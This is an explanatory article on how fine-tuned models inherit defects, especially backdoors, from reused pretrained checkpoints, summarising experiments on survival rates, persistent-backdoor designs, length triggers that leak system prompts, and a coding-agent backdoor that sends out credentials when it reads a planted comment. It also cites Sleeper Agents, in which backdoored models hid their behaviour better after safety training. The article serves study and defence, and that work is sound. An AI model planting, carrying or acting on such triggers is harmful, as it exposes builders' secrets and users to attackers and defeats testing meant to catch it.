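# Defects that fine-tuned AI models inherit from reused pretrained checkpoints

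## Reused checkpoints and what it means to inherit a defect

Most AI models in use today were built from a model that someone else trained. Training a large neural network from scratch takes more data and computing power than most organisations have, so a fairly small number of laboratories do it and publish the results as checkpoints. A checkpoint is a file of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Other developers download the file, fine-tune the model by training it further on their own data, and build a product on it. The model they start from is the parent model, and the result is the fine-tuned model. Anyone who made or altered the checkpoint earlier is upstream of the developers who adapt and deploy it, who are downstream.

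Reusing a pretrained checkpoint saves a great deal of money, but a defect in the checkpoint can turn up in products whose makers did not cause it and cannot easily see it.

### One model, four parties

A developer first pretrains a network on a very large, general collection of data. For language models, this mostly means learning to predict the next fragment of text. The developer may then publish the resulting checkpoint, as the Chinese company Alibaba did in August 2026 when it released Qwen3.8-27B, a model with about 27 billion weights, for anyone to download.

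Suppose an insurer takes the file and fine-tunes it on several thousand of its own claims letters. A third party, often a volunteer, then shrinks the insurer's model by quantization, storing each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces a model with 27 billion weights from about 54 gigabytes to about 13.5, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. The same party usually converts the file to GGUF, a format for running language models on personal computers. Finally, a fourth party puts the GGUF file inside an app, perhaps knowing little about it beyond its name.

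Real chains are less orderly. Some people quantize the original checkpoint directly, and others alter its behaviour first. In late October 2026, the *Models* page of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing checkpoints, listed 7.52 million downloads for Alibaba's own Qwen3.8-27B and 1.73 million for one user's altered version, a GGUF file labelled "Uncensored". Sometimes a copy has more downloads than the original. A model called flint had 14,000 downloads from its developer's page, while a GGUF copy by Unsloth, an outside group that specialises in such conversions, had 178,000. Making a copy takes little skill. One user made a GGUF version of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model with an online converter in February 2026, according to a model card in the dataset *training methods bootstrap*.

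### What builders change when they fine-tune

Fine-tuning methods differ in how much of the parent model they can change. In fixed-feature transfer, the builder trains only a new last layer and freezes everything before it. The frozen layers turn an input, such as an image, into a list of features, and the new layer learns to sort those features into new categories. Full fine-tuning can change every weight.

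A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, is somewhere between the two. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers, the builder leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B with 16 columns and A with 16 rows. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. Together B and A hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. People often share an adapter as a separate small file, which is useless without its parent checkpoint.

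Builders also choose a training objective. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example outputs, such as good answers to customers' questions. Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the model produce its own outputs and rewards those that score well on a task, such as code that passes its tests. Either method works with full fine-tuning or an adapter, and many builders use SFT first and then RL.

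### How much reuse there is

Hugging Face listed 3,192,960 public models in late October 2026. It had passed two million during 2025, according to its spring review of open-source AI (Hugging Face, 2026). Nvidia, which announced in September 2026 that it was buying the site for $12.9 billion, said more than 200,000 companies rely on it, according to *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'* (Yildirim, 2026).

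A large part of the Hugging Face catalogue consists of adaptations. In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from the Qwen family alone. That is about half of the more than 300,000 that Alibaba claims, as TNW pointed out in *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*, and the total depends on what counts as a derivative. The number is growing steadily, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the August count, according to Constellation Research. By the end of November the total had passed 170,000, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face报告* (2026). Most derivatives seem to be adapters. *hf derivatives monthly*, an undated table on Hugging Face, lists 134,553 Qwen derivatives, of which 94,320 are adapters and 28,908 are fine-tuned models.

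Outsiders also make nearly all conversions. Qwen's own team published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Someone who runs a Qwen model from a GGUF file is therefore very likely trusting people who had no part in training it.

These counts miss some reuse and exaggerate the importance of the rest. They leave out private deployments, as TNW notes. A company that fine-tunes a checkpoint for its own product has no particular reason to upload the result. For example, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on another company's model and sold it as part of that tool. Most public models, meanwhile, have hardly any users. According to The AI Wire, 85.6% have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of the repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. Exposure to defects is concentrated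 in the same way, so one defect in a popular parent could matter more than defects in thousands of obscure models.

### Measuring inheritance

*ReMoS* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines a defect as a gap between what a model should output and what it does output on certain inputs. Defect inheritance occurs when inputs that cause misbehaviour in the parent model also cause it in the fine-tuned model. Later work has adopted this definition.

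*Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an inherited defect. A developer who wants to tell 200 species of bird apart downloads a public image model trained to recognize 1,000 categories, 59 of them birds, and fine-tunes it on bird photographs. An attacker downloads the same public model and finds small changes to photographs that cause the model to misclassify them. The changed photographs are also likely to fool the developer's model, even though the attacker has never had access to it.

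Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who can read and perhaps alter the parent, knows roughly what the fine-tuned model is for, and cannot see its weights or its training data. They used each of seven attacks from earlier papers to prepare manipulated inputs from the parent. Then they fine-tuned the parent in the ordinary way and measured the inheritance rate, which is the share of manipulated inputs that the fine-tuned model answers incorrectly.

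Four of the attacks use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. The other three use a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In the image experiments, one trigger was a Firefox logo pasted onto the picture.

| Models | Defect | How the attack works | Inheritance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
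| Image | Adversarial | Alters the image to disturb the parent's second-to-last layer | 58.01% |
| Image | Adversarial | Alters the image to activate as many of the parent's neurons as possible | 52.58% |
| Image | Backdoor | Trains the parent on mislabelled images that carry the trigger | 72.91% |
| Text | Adversarial | Swaps words one at a time, keeping the most damaging swap | 64.86% |
| Text | Adversarial | Replaces the words that matter most to the prediction | 94.73% |
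| Text | Backdoor | Trains the parent on mislabelled text that carries the trigger | 96.72% |
| Text | Backdoor | Alters the parent's weights so that the trigger outlasts fine-tuning | 97.85% |

The two text backdoor figures are averages over two models and four pairings of the attacker's data with the builder's. In half of those pairings, the attacker used a different set of film reviews from the builder, but this made little difference. The lowest of the sixteen results was 88.15%, and seven were 100%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that text models fared worse than image models because a trigger word stands out more from its surroundings than a small picture does, and because the text models had more spare weights in which a backdoor could persist. They did not test either idea.

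The percentages are raw error rates on hostile inputs, so they include some errors that a model trained from scratch, with no parent to inherit from, would also make. For the image backdoor, most of the 72.91% does look inherited. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuned models erred roughly seven times as often as models repaired with their method, which resets weights that the new task seems not to need. The repaired models erred about as often as models trained from scratch. Inheritance may not account for as much of the error in other rows.

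The larger reservation about these results is their age. The experiments used two image networks, ResNet18 and ResNet50, with 11 and 25 million weights, and two text models, RoBERTa and the 110-million-weight BERT. All of them learned narrow classification tasks. Qwen3.8-27B is roughly 250 times the size of BERT, and its users mostly want it to write text or code. The seven rates show that inheritance happens and can be close to total, but they don't predict how often it will happen in a current chatbot. The results are still more relevant than their age suggests, because small models do much of the everyday work. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads on Hugging Face, according to The AI Wire's summary, and 13 of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022.

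### Why a checkpoint is harder to fix than a library

Programmers have dealt with inherited faults for decades, since nearly all software includes libraries that other people wrote. Zhang and colleagues compare defects inherited from pretrained models to Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL encryption library that exposed many of the applications built on it. Attackers can exploit a public checkpoint in much the same way as a public library. Anyone can study it, find a weakness and try to exploit that weakness in products built on it, even if the products' own workings are secret.

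Defects are harder to find and fix in a reused model than in a reused software library. When a library function divides by a number that might be zero, a programmer can read the code and point to the line. A model's decision logic is spread across millions or billions of weights, and no one can tell what an individual weight means from its value. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the formal definition of open-source AI, so a downstream team usually cannot inspect what went into the parent model, let alone rebuild it without the faulty part.

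An inherited defect is also harder to repair than a bug in ordinary software. OpenSSL's maintainers corrected Heartbleed with a small code change, and the operators of affected servers installed the new version. If Alibaba found a backdoor in one of its checkpoints and published a clean replacement, the insurer's model would not change, because its weights are a separate set of numbers derived from the faulty ones, and there is no patch to merge into them. The insurer would have to fine-tune the replacement, repeat its tests and persuade everyone who had made a quantized copy to redo the work. An adapter makes this somewhat easier because it can be attached to the new checkpoint, but it was trained on the old weights, so only testing will show whether it still works.

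### Where the defects come from

Some defects, such as backdoors, are planted deliberately. An attacker who controls a checkpoint trains the hidden behaviour into it, or edits the weights directly, and publishes the file under a plausible name. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary testing is a poor way to find the backdoor.

Other defects arise during training without anyone intending them. A model trained on text or images in which one sex nearly always appears in a certain occupation may keep making that association after a builder has adapted it to something else. Weakness to adversarial examples is also unintended. An attacker exploits it but did not create it, and even an honest publisher's checkpoint will have some. Zhang and colleagues' definition suits adversarial examples well but biases rather badly, because a bias usually shows in error rates or choices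 that differ between groups of people rather than in a single wrong answer, and a builder has to compare many outputs to see it.

The remaining defects enter when someone compresses or converts the file. Rounding the weights to fewer bits can change what the model does, and a conversion can damage the chat template, the small script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. These faults can be accidents or sabotage. The original model does not have them, but a builder who starts from the converted copy inherits them from that copy. The builder can look for these faults by running the original and the copy on the same inputs and comparing the results. This check does not reveal defects that were already in the original, such as a backdoor or a bias, because they produce the same behaviour in both.

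## Why fine-tuning leaves upstream behaviour in place

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on the builder's data. A hidden behaviour that never appears on those data causes no errors there, so training does not directly correct it. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, illustrate this with a linear classifier simple enough to follow by hand.

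### A model with two weights

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The logistic function σ turns the score into a probability: σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s), so a score of 0 gives 0.5. Training works by gradient descent. The gradient is the direction in which the loss, a measure of error, rises fastest, and each training step moves the weights a little the other way. For an input x with correct label y, either 0 or 1, the gradient is

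(σ(w·x) − y) x

where w·x is the score. The part in brackets is a single number, the size of the error, so every step is a multiple of the input x. If one of the numbers in x is 0, the weight for that number does not move.

Suppose the parent model has weights (2, 3), and its second input is 1 when a trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. A builder wants the input (1, 0) to belong to class 0. The builder doesn't know about the trigger, so the second input is 0 in all the fine-tuning data. The parent gives (1, 0) a probability of 0.88 of being in class 1, so the error is 0.88. With a learning rate (step size) of 1, the first step changes the weights to (1.12, 3), and after five steps they are about (−1, 3).

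| Input | Parent, weights (2, 3) | Fine-tuned model, weights (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), no trigger | score 2, probability 0.88 | score −1, probability 0.27 |
| (1, 1), trigger present | score 5, probability 0.99 | score 2, probability 0.88 |

The fine-tuned model has learned its new task on ordinary inputs. The trigger still adds 3 to the score, as it did in the parent, which is enough to reverse the answer. More passes over the same data would not help, because every step would still have 0 as its second entry.

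Fine-tuning a linear classifier by gradient descent can change its weights only in directions that are combinations of the training inputs. Salman and colleagues assume fewer training examples than input dimensions, so the weights in some directions cannot change. One of their datasets has 2,040 training photographs of flowers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a linear classifier fine-tuned on those photographs would keep its parent's weights in at least 148,488 independent directions.

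A real trigger is unlikely to lie entirely in the directions that fine-tuning leaves untouched. If the trigger in the example were the pattern (0.5, 1), it would add 4 to the parent's score but only 2.5 to the fine-tuned model's, so fine-tuning would have weakened it. Training on data that contradict the backdoor weakens it much more. Two training steps on the input (1, 1) with the label 0 would take the weights from (−1, 3) to (−2.44, 1.56), and the triggered input would then score −0.88, a probability of 0.29. But a builder can supply such examples only by knowing the trigger or finding it by chance.

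Weight decay shrinks every weight at each step, whether or not the data use it, but very slowly at the learning rates people use for fine-tuning. According to PyTorch's *AdamW* page, each step of this widely used training algorithm multiplies a weight by 1 minus the learning rate times the decay setting, which is 0.01 by default. With a learning rate of 0.00005, 3,000 steps would shrink a weight of 3 to 2.9955. With a decay setting of 0.1, which *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives as typical for training language models, the result would be 2.955, and halving the weight would take about 139,000 steps. In Sentence Transformers, a library for training text models, *Training Arguments* sets decay to zero by default, so builders who keep that setting get no shrinkage from it.

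AdamW does weaken the argument in another way. It rescales each weight's step separately, so weights with small gradients can move about as far as weights with large ones. A weight whose gradient is always exactly zero still stays where it is, but a trigger spread over many inputs is no longer exactly protected, as it is under plain gradient descent.

### What changes in a deep network

In a deep network, the output depends on all the layers, and a change made for one input can affect others. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, studied the simplest such case, a linear network with two layers. The first layer turns the input into features, and the second, the head, turns the features into an output. They proved that full fine-tuning leaves the features unchanged for any input direction absent from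 the training data. But fine-tuning also changes the head, which uses all the features. If a trigger produces a feature of 3 and fine-tuning cuts the head's weight on that feature from 1 to 0.5, the trigger's effect falls by half even though the feature is unchanged.

In real networks, fine-tuning also shifts the features of inputs unlike the training data. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 image model to recognise 17 kinds of animal, then measured how far the features had shifted. The average shift was 0.0188 for new images similar to the training ones, such as black bears. It was 0.0167, or 89% as much, for varieties of the same animals that were missing from the training data, such as polar bears. Polar bears look a lot like black bears, so the features of a stranger input, such as an unusual trigger, might shift less. Still, the linear case suggests a bigger difference than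 the one measured. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) also found that full fine-tuning damages features learned in pretraining in small nonlinear networks.

Because of this sharing, fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor even when the training data doesn't contain its trigger. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that clean supervised fine-tuning cut one backdoor's attack success rate from 100% to 20%.

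A version of the linear rule also holds for deep networks, at least for small training steps. In the linear model, training on x changes the score of another input x′ in proportion to x·x′, the inner product of the two inputs (multiply matching numbers and add the results). In a deep network, the inner product of two gradients replaces x·x′. These gradients describe how the outputs for x and x′ depend on the weights. Training on one input can therefore change the output for another that looks nothing like it, if both outputs depend on the same weights. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that this gradient-based similarity between inputs stays fairly stable during training in an example with handwritten digits, and *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites a similar result for fine-tuning language models.

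If the similarities stayed exactly fixed, fine-tuning would behave like training a linear model whose inputs are gradients. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this on 14 language tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* and found that fine-tuning often behaved this way when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that penalising distance from the parent's weights can keep fine-tuning close to the linear case, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can depart from it.

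### Strength and compatibility

Zhan and colleagues apply the same reasoning directly to a backdoor. They define the backdoor loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present, averaged over triggered inputs. A low loss means a strong backdoor. After one step of clean training,

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η (G_bd · G_cl)

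where η is the learning rate, G_bd is the gradient of the backdoor loss and G_cl is the gradient of the loss on the builder's clean data. This is a first-order expansion: it treats the loss as a straight slope over the length of one step and ignores curvature.

If the inner product of the clean-task and backdoor gradients is positive, a step that improves the clean task also lowers the backdoor loss, and the builder unknowingly strengthens the backdoor. The step weakens the backdoor if the inner product is negative and has little effect on it if the inner product is near zero. *Past, Future, All at Once* (2026) uses the same first-order expansion to look for updates that preserve a model's old skills, and points out that an update need only be at right angles to one gradient in a space with as many dimensions as there are weights. A large layer allows many such updates, and fine-tuning may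 preserve a backdoor in the same way by accident.

In the two-weight example, the attacker wants (1, 1) in class 1, so the backdoor gradient at the parent's weights is (σ(5) − 1)(1, 1), or about (−0.0067, −0.0067). The clean gradient is (0.88, 0). Their inner product is −0.0059, so the formula predicts that the first step will raise the backdoor loss from 0.0067 to 0.0126. The loss actually rises to 0.0161, and the prediction is off because a learning rate of 1 is far too large for the approximation to be accurate. The loss rises because the builder and the attacker want opposite answers for inputs that share their first number. This is also why the triggered probability fell from 0.99 to 0.88 even though the trigger's weight did not change.

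The trigger still worked after that weakening because its weight was large to begin with. If the weight had been 0.5 instead of 3, the fine-tuned model would have given the triggered input a score of −0.5, and the attack would have failed.

Zhan and colleagues define two quantities, strength and compatibility. Strength is the negative logarithm of the backdoor loss, with a tiny constant added to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Compatibility is the inner product of the clean and backdoor gradients divided by the length of the backdoor gradient, which measures how much of the clean gradient lies along the backdoor's. Before any clean training, the ordinary backdoor in their 7-billion-weight model had a strength of 10.9, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.00002. At that level the attack works nearly every time, so two backdoors can both have an attack success rate of 100% and still differ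 greatly in strength. Compatibility was negative in all three sizes of model they tested (−0.121, −0.079 and −0.135), which fits with clean fine-tuning having weakened all three backdoors.

To test the effect of strength separately, researchers made variants of one backdoored model with compatibility held between −0.009 and 0.008, then gave each the same clean fine-tuning. Afterwards, the weakest variants had an attack success rate of 23%, and the strongest had up to 95%. When the researchers instead varied compatibility within two narrow bands of strength, backdoor survival generally rose with compatibility, with some dips.

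The sweep is good evidence that strength matters, but the size of the effect is less certain. Zhan and colleagues say they could separate the two factors only approximately, and that their expansion describes a single step, not a whole training run or the effects of reinforcement learning. The strength results illustrate the second limit. With compatibility so close to zero, the formula predicts almost no change from the first step, yet the weakest variants ended at 23%, so most of the erosion presumably came later, after the gradients had changed. The sweep also used an earlier split of the data in which some examples appeared in both the attacker's material and the builder's. An ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model kept 40% attack success under that split and 20% under a stricter one, so the sweep's percentages may be too high for an attacker who has none of the builder's data.

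Results from other groups agree only partly. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, compared two triggers in a small language model by how similar their gradients were to the clean task's. After clean fine-tuning, attack success fell from 100% to 70% for the trigger with a similarity of 0.20 and stayed at 100% for the one with a similarity of 0.60. The more similar trigger persisted better, as expected, but any positive similarity should have reinforced the trigger, including 0.20. The mismatch may arise because Cui and colleagues measured gradients at the output of the last layer rather than over all the weights. In image models, Salman and colleagues found no clear link between how often a trigger appeared in the parent's training data and how far its effect carried over. However, frequency is a different measure of strength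 from Zhan's, and their builder also replaced the parent's last layer, discarding whatever part of the association was stored there.

### Frozen layers and adapters

In fixed-feature transfer, a trigger has the same effect on the fine-tuned model's features as on the parent's. But the new last layer, which maps those features to an output, starts from random weights, so the fine-tuned model may inherit the parent's sensitivity to the trigger without inheriting the particular wrong answer.

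The argument about leftover directions is also weaker at the last layer. ResNet-18, the image network in most of Salman and colleagues' experiments, passes only 512 features to its last layer, and a few thousand photographs can cover all 512 directions. Carry-over then depends on the trigger disturbing features that the new task uses for something else. Salman and colleagues found that planted biases carried over whether they trained only the last layer or every layer, but less with full fine-tuning, where other architectures resisted better than ResNet-18.

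Freezing part of a language model can have a similar effect. Cui and colleagues took a model with a backdoor designed to persist and fine-tuned it on mathematics and programming. Full fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate to 67%, but the rate stayed at 100% when they froze some of the weights. It also stayed at 100% when they left every weight free and mixed in clean examples from the backdoor's original task, a common way to stop a model from forgetting. In this case, at least, measures that protected the old skill also preserved the backdoor.

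The matrix B in a low-rank adapter's correction BA usually starts at zero (*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation*, 2025), so the model begins training as an exact copy of the parent. The correction could in principle cancel a backdoor, but training on clean data does little to push it in that direction. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) planted two kinds of trigger in three language models and fine-tuned them on three text classification tasks. Afterwards, attack success was 84% to 100% with standard adapters and 9% to 100% with full fine-tuning.

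The usual explanation is that an adapter has too low a rank, meaning that it can change the matrix in only a few independent directions. Luong and Chen put more weight on the size of the correction and where it points. For a linear classifier, they derive how far one would have to scale up the adapter for the correct answer to beat the attacker's:

scale > (b / a) × (σ_parent / σ_adapter)

Here σ_parent and σ_adapter are the largest singular values of the two matrices, meaning the most that each matrix can stretch an input. b measures how strongly the parent pushes triggered inputs towards the attacker's answer. a measures how strongly the adapter supports the right answer on clean inputs, minus the amount by which the trigger can disturb that support. If a and b were equal and the parent's largest singular value were 20 times the adapter's, a scale above 20 would be enough. In the paper's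 measurements, the adapter's value was far smaller than the parent's in every layer. Scaling up a trained adapter in a LLaMA model barely changed attack success at first and then reduced it sharply, much as the formula predicts, but at a scale of 128 accuracy on ordinary inputs also fell.

Adapter rank probably has some effect on how much upstream behaviour survives fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that the loss of ordinary skills depended on rank. After instruction training on code, models scored 0.509 on tests of earlier abilities with a rank-64 adapter and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. After training on mathematics, models with a rank-256 adapter lost nearly as much of their earlier ability as fully fine-tuned models did.

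### Small datasets and short training

A small dataset covers fewer directions and is less likely to contain anything resembling the trigger. Short training limits how far the weights can move, and *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* found that forgetting tends to grow as training goes on. But further training on the same examples changes the weights less and less, because the error in the gradient formula, σ(w·x) − y, approaches zero as the model fits them.

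Zhan and colleagues saw something like this when they kept training their 7-billion-weight model. Another 3,100 steps on the original 5,000 examples reduced attack success only from 20% to 17%. Starting from a model saved near the end of that run, 3,100 steps on 4,871 new examples reduced it to 2%. The new examples recorded failed attempts at programming tasks, while the originals recorded successful ones, so novelty may not be the only reason for the larger drop. Even so, a builder who wants to weaken an unknown backdoor would probably do better to find more varied data than to repeat the old data.

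The kind of fine-tuning data seems to matter at least as much as the amount. In Luong and Chen's experiments, full fine-tuning left attack success between 9% and 78% when the attacker planted the backdoor using one set of film reviews and the builder trained on another. When the attacker used film reviews but the builder trained the model to judge whether sentences were grammatical, attack success never fell below 98%. New film reviews resemble the triggered inputs in everything but the trigger, and many carry a label that opposes the attacker's. Sentences labelled for grammar do much less to weaken the association between the trigger and the attacker's label.

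The mechanism therefore implies that a defect tends to survive fine-tuning when the new data neither exercise the weights behind it nor contradict what it does. Experiments on backdoors, biases and adversarial examples can test this prediction.

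## Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

Measured survival rates for backdoors range from 0% to 100%. The highest rates come from experiments in which the builder froze part of the parent model or the attacker designed the backdoor to survive fine-tuning. Training every weight usually weakens an ordinary backdoor but often doesn't remove it completely, and reinforcement learning afterwards has done little to remove what is left.

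### Early tests on images and text

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg tested whether a fine-tuned model could inherit a backdoor. They trained a network to recognise three classes of US traffic sign and planted a backdoor that made it misread signs with a small yellow square on them. The network classified 86.4% of clean signs correctly, but only 1.3% of signs with the square. They then adapted it to Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. They froze the convolutional layers, which turn an image into features, and retrained the three layers after them from scratch.

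The Swedish network built from the backdoored US network identified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of signs with the square. A second Swedish network, built from a parent without the backdoor, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The square therefore reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points in the first network and 2.5 in the second, so the backdoor accounts for a loss of about 11 points, a small fraction of its effect in the parent. The neurons that responded to the square in the US network still responded in the Swedish one, but the new layers had never been trained to produce the backdoor's wrong answers. A strengthened version of the backdoor cut accuracy on signs with the square to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.

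Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, showed that an inherited backdoor could also produce one particular wrong answer. Their "latent" backdoor ties a trigger to the internal features of a category that the parent model doesn't have, such as the face of a certain politician. The backdoor does nothing until a builder adds that politician as a category. The builder then unknowingly completes it by fine-tuning, which links the features to the new label. Testing the parent's outputs cannot reveal the backdoor, because the parent has no label for that politician.

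In the main tests, the builder froze the early layers, as the attacker's instructions recommended. The attack then succeeded against the fine-tuned models 96.6% of the time on handwritten digits and 100% of the time on traffic signs, faces and irises. On three of the tasks, accuracy on ordinary inputs was slightly higher than in models fine-tuned from a clean parent. On faces it was 91.8% instead of 97.4%, a drop that a builder might have noticed if they had a clean model to compare. The instruction to freeze layers would not have looked odd, because tutorials from Google and Facebook suggested training only the last layer.

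Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, planted backdoors in BERT, using rare letter pairs such as "cf" as triggers. They then fine-tuned all its weights, leaving no layers frozen, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When negative reviews contained the trigger, a clean model classified 4.2% of them as positive. A fine-tuned model with an ordinary backdoor, planted using the builder's own dataset, classified 100% of them as positive.

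Results varied more when the attacker lacked the builder's data. An ordinary backdoor still reached 100% when planted with Yelp or Amazon reviews, but only 14.5% with IMDb film reviews. A version designed to withstand fine-tuning reached at least 99.8% with all three.

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, tested whether backdoors in larger language models survive safety training. The backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs that provoke bad behaviour. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so that they hid the behaviour better. Safety training is in one respect a harder test than ordinary fine-tuning, such as adapting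 a checkpoint to insurance letters, because it is meant to remove unsafe behaviour.

### Why the early results disagree

Some of the same research suggests that fine-tuning removes backdoors. Yao and colleagues put one of their latent backdoors in layer 14 of a 16-layer face recognition model. When the builder also trained any earlier layer, attack success dropped to 0%. They also assumed that transfer learning would completely disrupt an ordinary backdoor in the parent model.

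*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) reported that carefully designed fine-tuning was enough to remove backdoors with little harm to the model. Liu and colleagues had argued earlier that fine-tuning alone could not remove them, and later work on images tends to support Liu. A 2024 survey, *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, describes a study in which fine-tuning various parts of a network was largely ineffective. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tested ordinary fine-tuning against four attacks, using all the clean data available, and most of the backdoors stayed strong. The exception was BadNets, a simple attack in which the attacker mislabels training examples that carry a fixed trigger.

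Whether a latent backdoor survives fine-tuning depends largely on which layers the builder freezes. The backdoor works because the parent's early layers produce nearly the same features for a triggered image as for an image of the target person. If the builder freezes those layers, the fine-tuned model keeps this match, so whatever its later layers learn about the target also applies to the triggered image. Training the early layers changes the features and can break the match.

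But Kurita and colleagues trained every layer, and their backdoors often survived completely. In their experiments, the learning rate mattered most. Raising it from 0.00002 to 0.00005 reduced the success rate of the more durable backdoor from 100% to 65.0%. Using smaller batches alone left the rate at 99.7%, and adding a little weight decay left it at 100%. Combining the higher learning rate with smaller batches reduced the rate to 39.5% for the ordinary backdoor and 63.1% for the more durable one.

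Kurita and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning at close to the highest learning rate the model can tolerate may be an effective countermeasure. However, the more aggressive settings lowered even a clean model's accuracy from 92.9% to 90.9%, and raising the rate doesn't always work. In toxic comment detection, when the attacker had the builder's data, the durable backdoor still worked on 100% of triggered inputs at the higher rate. In spam detection, learning rates above 0.00002 made training break down, so the countermeasure couldn't be used.

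### Several rounds of training

A deployed model may be fine-tuned more than once. Cui and colleagues therefore fine-tuned three small language models twice after planting backdoors that made them refuse to answer. The first round used clean film reviews, the same task the attacker had used. The second used programming and mathematics problems, with some film reviews mixed in to preserve the earlier skill. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate before fine-tuning, after the first round and after the second.

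| Backdoor | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with a fixed trigger | 100% → 70% → under 30% | 87% → 4% → 2% | 46% → 0% → 0% |
| Trigger chosen to work well at release | 100% → 91% → 15% | 100% → 77% → 29% | 100% → 4% → 17% |
| Direct edit of the weights | 69% → 48% → 51% | 49% → 53% → 55% | 53% → 54% → 52% |
| Designed to persist | 100% → 100% → 99% | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% |

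Cui and colleagues put the losses of earlier methods at 50% to 70%, but their results range from no loss to complete loss. The ordinary backdoors did worst, and in the 1.5-billion-weight model the attack had worked less than half the time even before fine-tuning. Backdoors made by editing the weights directly hardly weakened, though they were never very reliable. The clearest difference is between backdoors that were merely planted and the one designed to persist, which also kept 98% when the two rounds came in the opposite order.

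The persistent backdoor's near-perfect success rate depends on the film reviews in the second round. Without them, its success rate in the largest model fell to 67%. The method was also less effective when Zhan and colleagues adapted it to a coding agent with 7 billion weights. After clean fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 40% for an ordinary backdoor.

All the triggers so far are unusual patterns that a builder's data would probably not contain. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input instead. Once a conversation passed a certain length, the model revealed its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives it. The researchers planted this behaviour using programming data and then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The attack then succeeded less often, but the model still printed its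 system prompt instead of a topic on about 40% of triggered inputs.

The fine-tuned model's accuracy on news was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for one built from a clean parent, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the problem to the builder. A length trigger is also hard to train away by accident. In a separate experiment, Wen and colleagues mixed 100 long but correctly labelled examples into the poisoned training data, and the backdoor still worked on 94.9% of inputs over the threshold. The success rate fell further, to 78.12%, for a backdoor set to one exact length.

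### Coding agents through SFT and RL

Zhan and colleagues followed a backdoor through both stages a company might use to build a coding agent, a model that fixes software by reading files and running commands. They used Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. The trigger was a short comment in code. When the agent read the comment, the backdoor made the agent send a file of passwords and access keys to the attacker.

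The builder in these experiments was honest and had none of the attacker's data. The builder first used supervised fine-tuning, with 3,000 updates on 5,000 records of successfully completed programming tasks. It then used reinforcement learning for 150 steps on 1,600 tasks, rewarding the agent for fixing the problem and giving partial credit for a patch that resembled the correct one. To test whether the backdoor survived, the researchers inserted the trigger at a random place in each of 100 partly completed sessions and checked whether the agent's next action was the attacker's command. Before the builder's training, the ordinary backdoor succeeded in all 100 sessions.

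| Model | Ordinary backdoor after SFT | Ordinary backdoor after RL | Strengthened backdoor after SFT | Strengthened backdoor after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion weights | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

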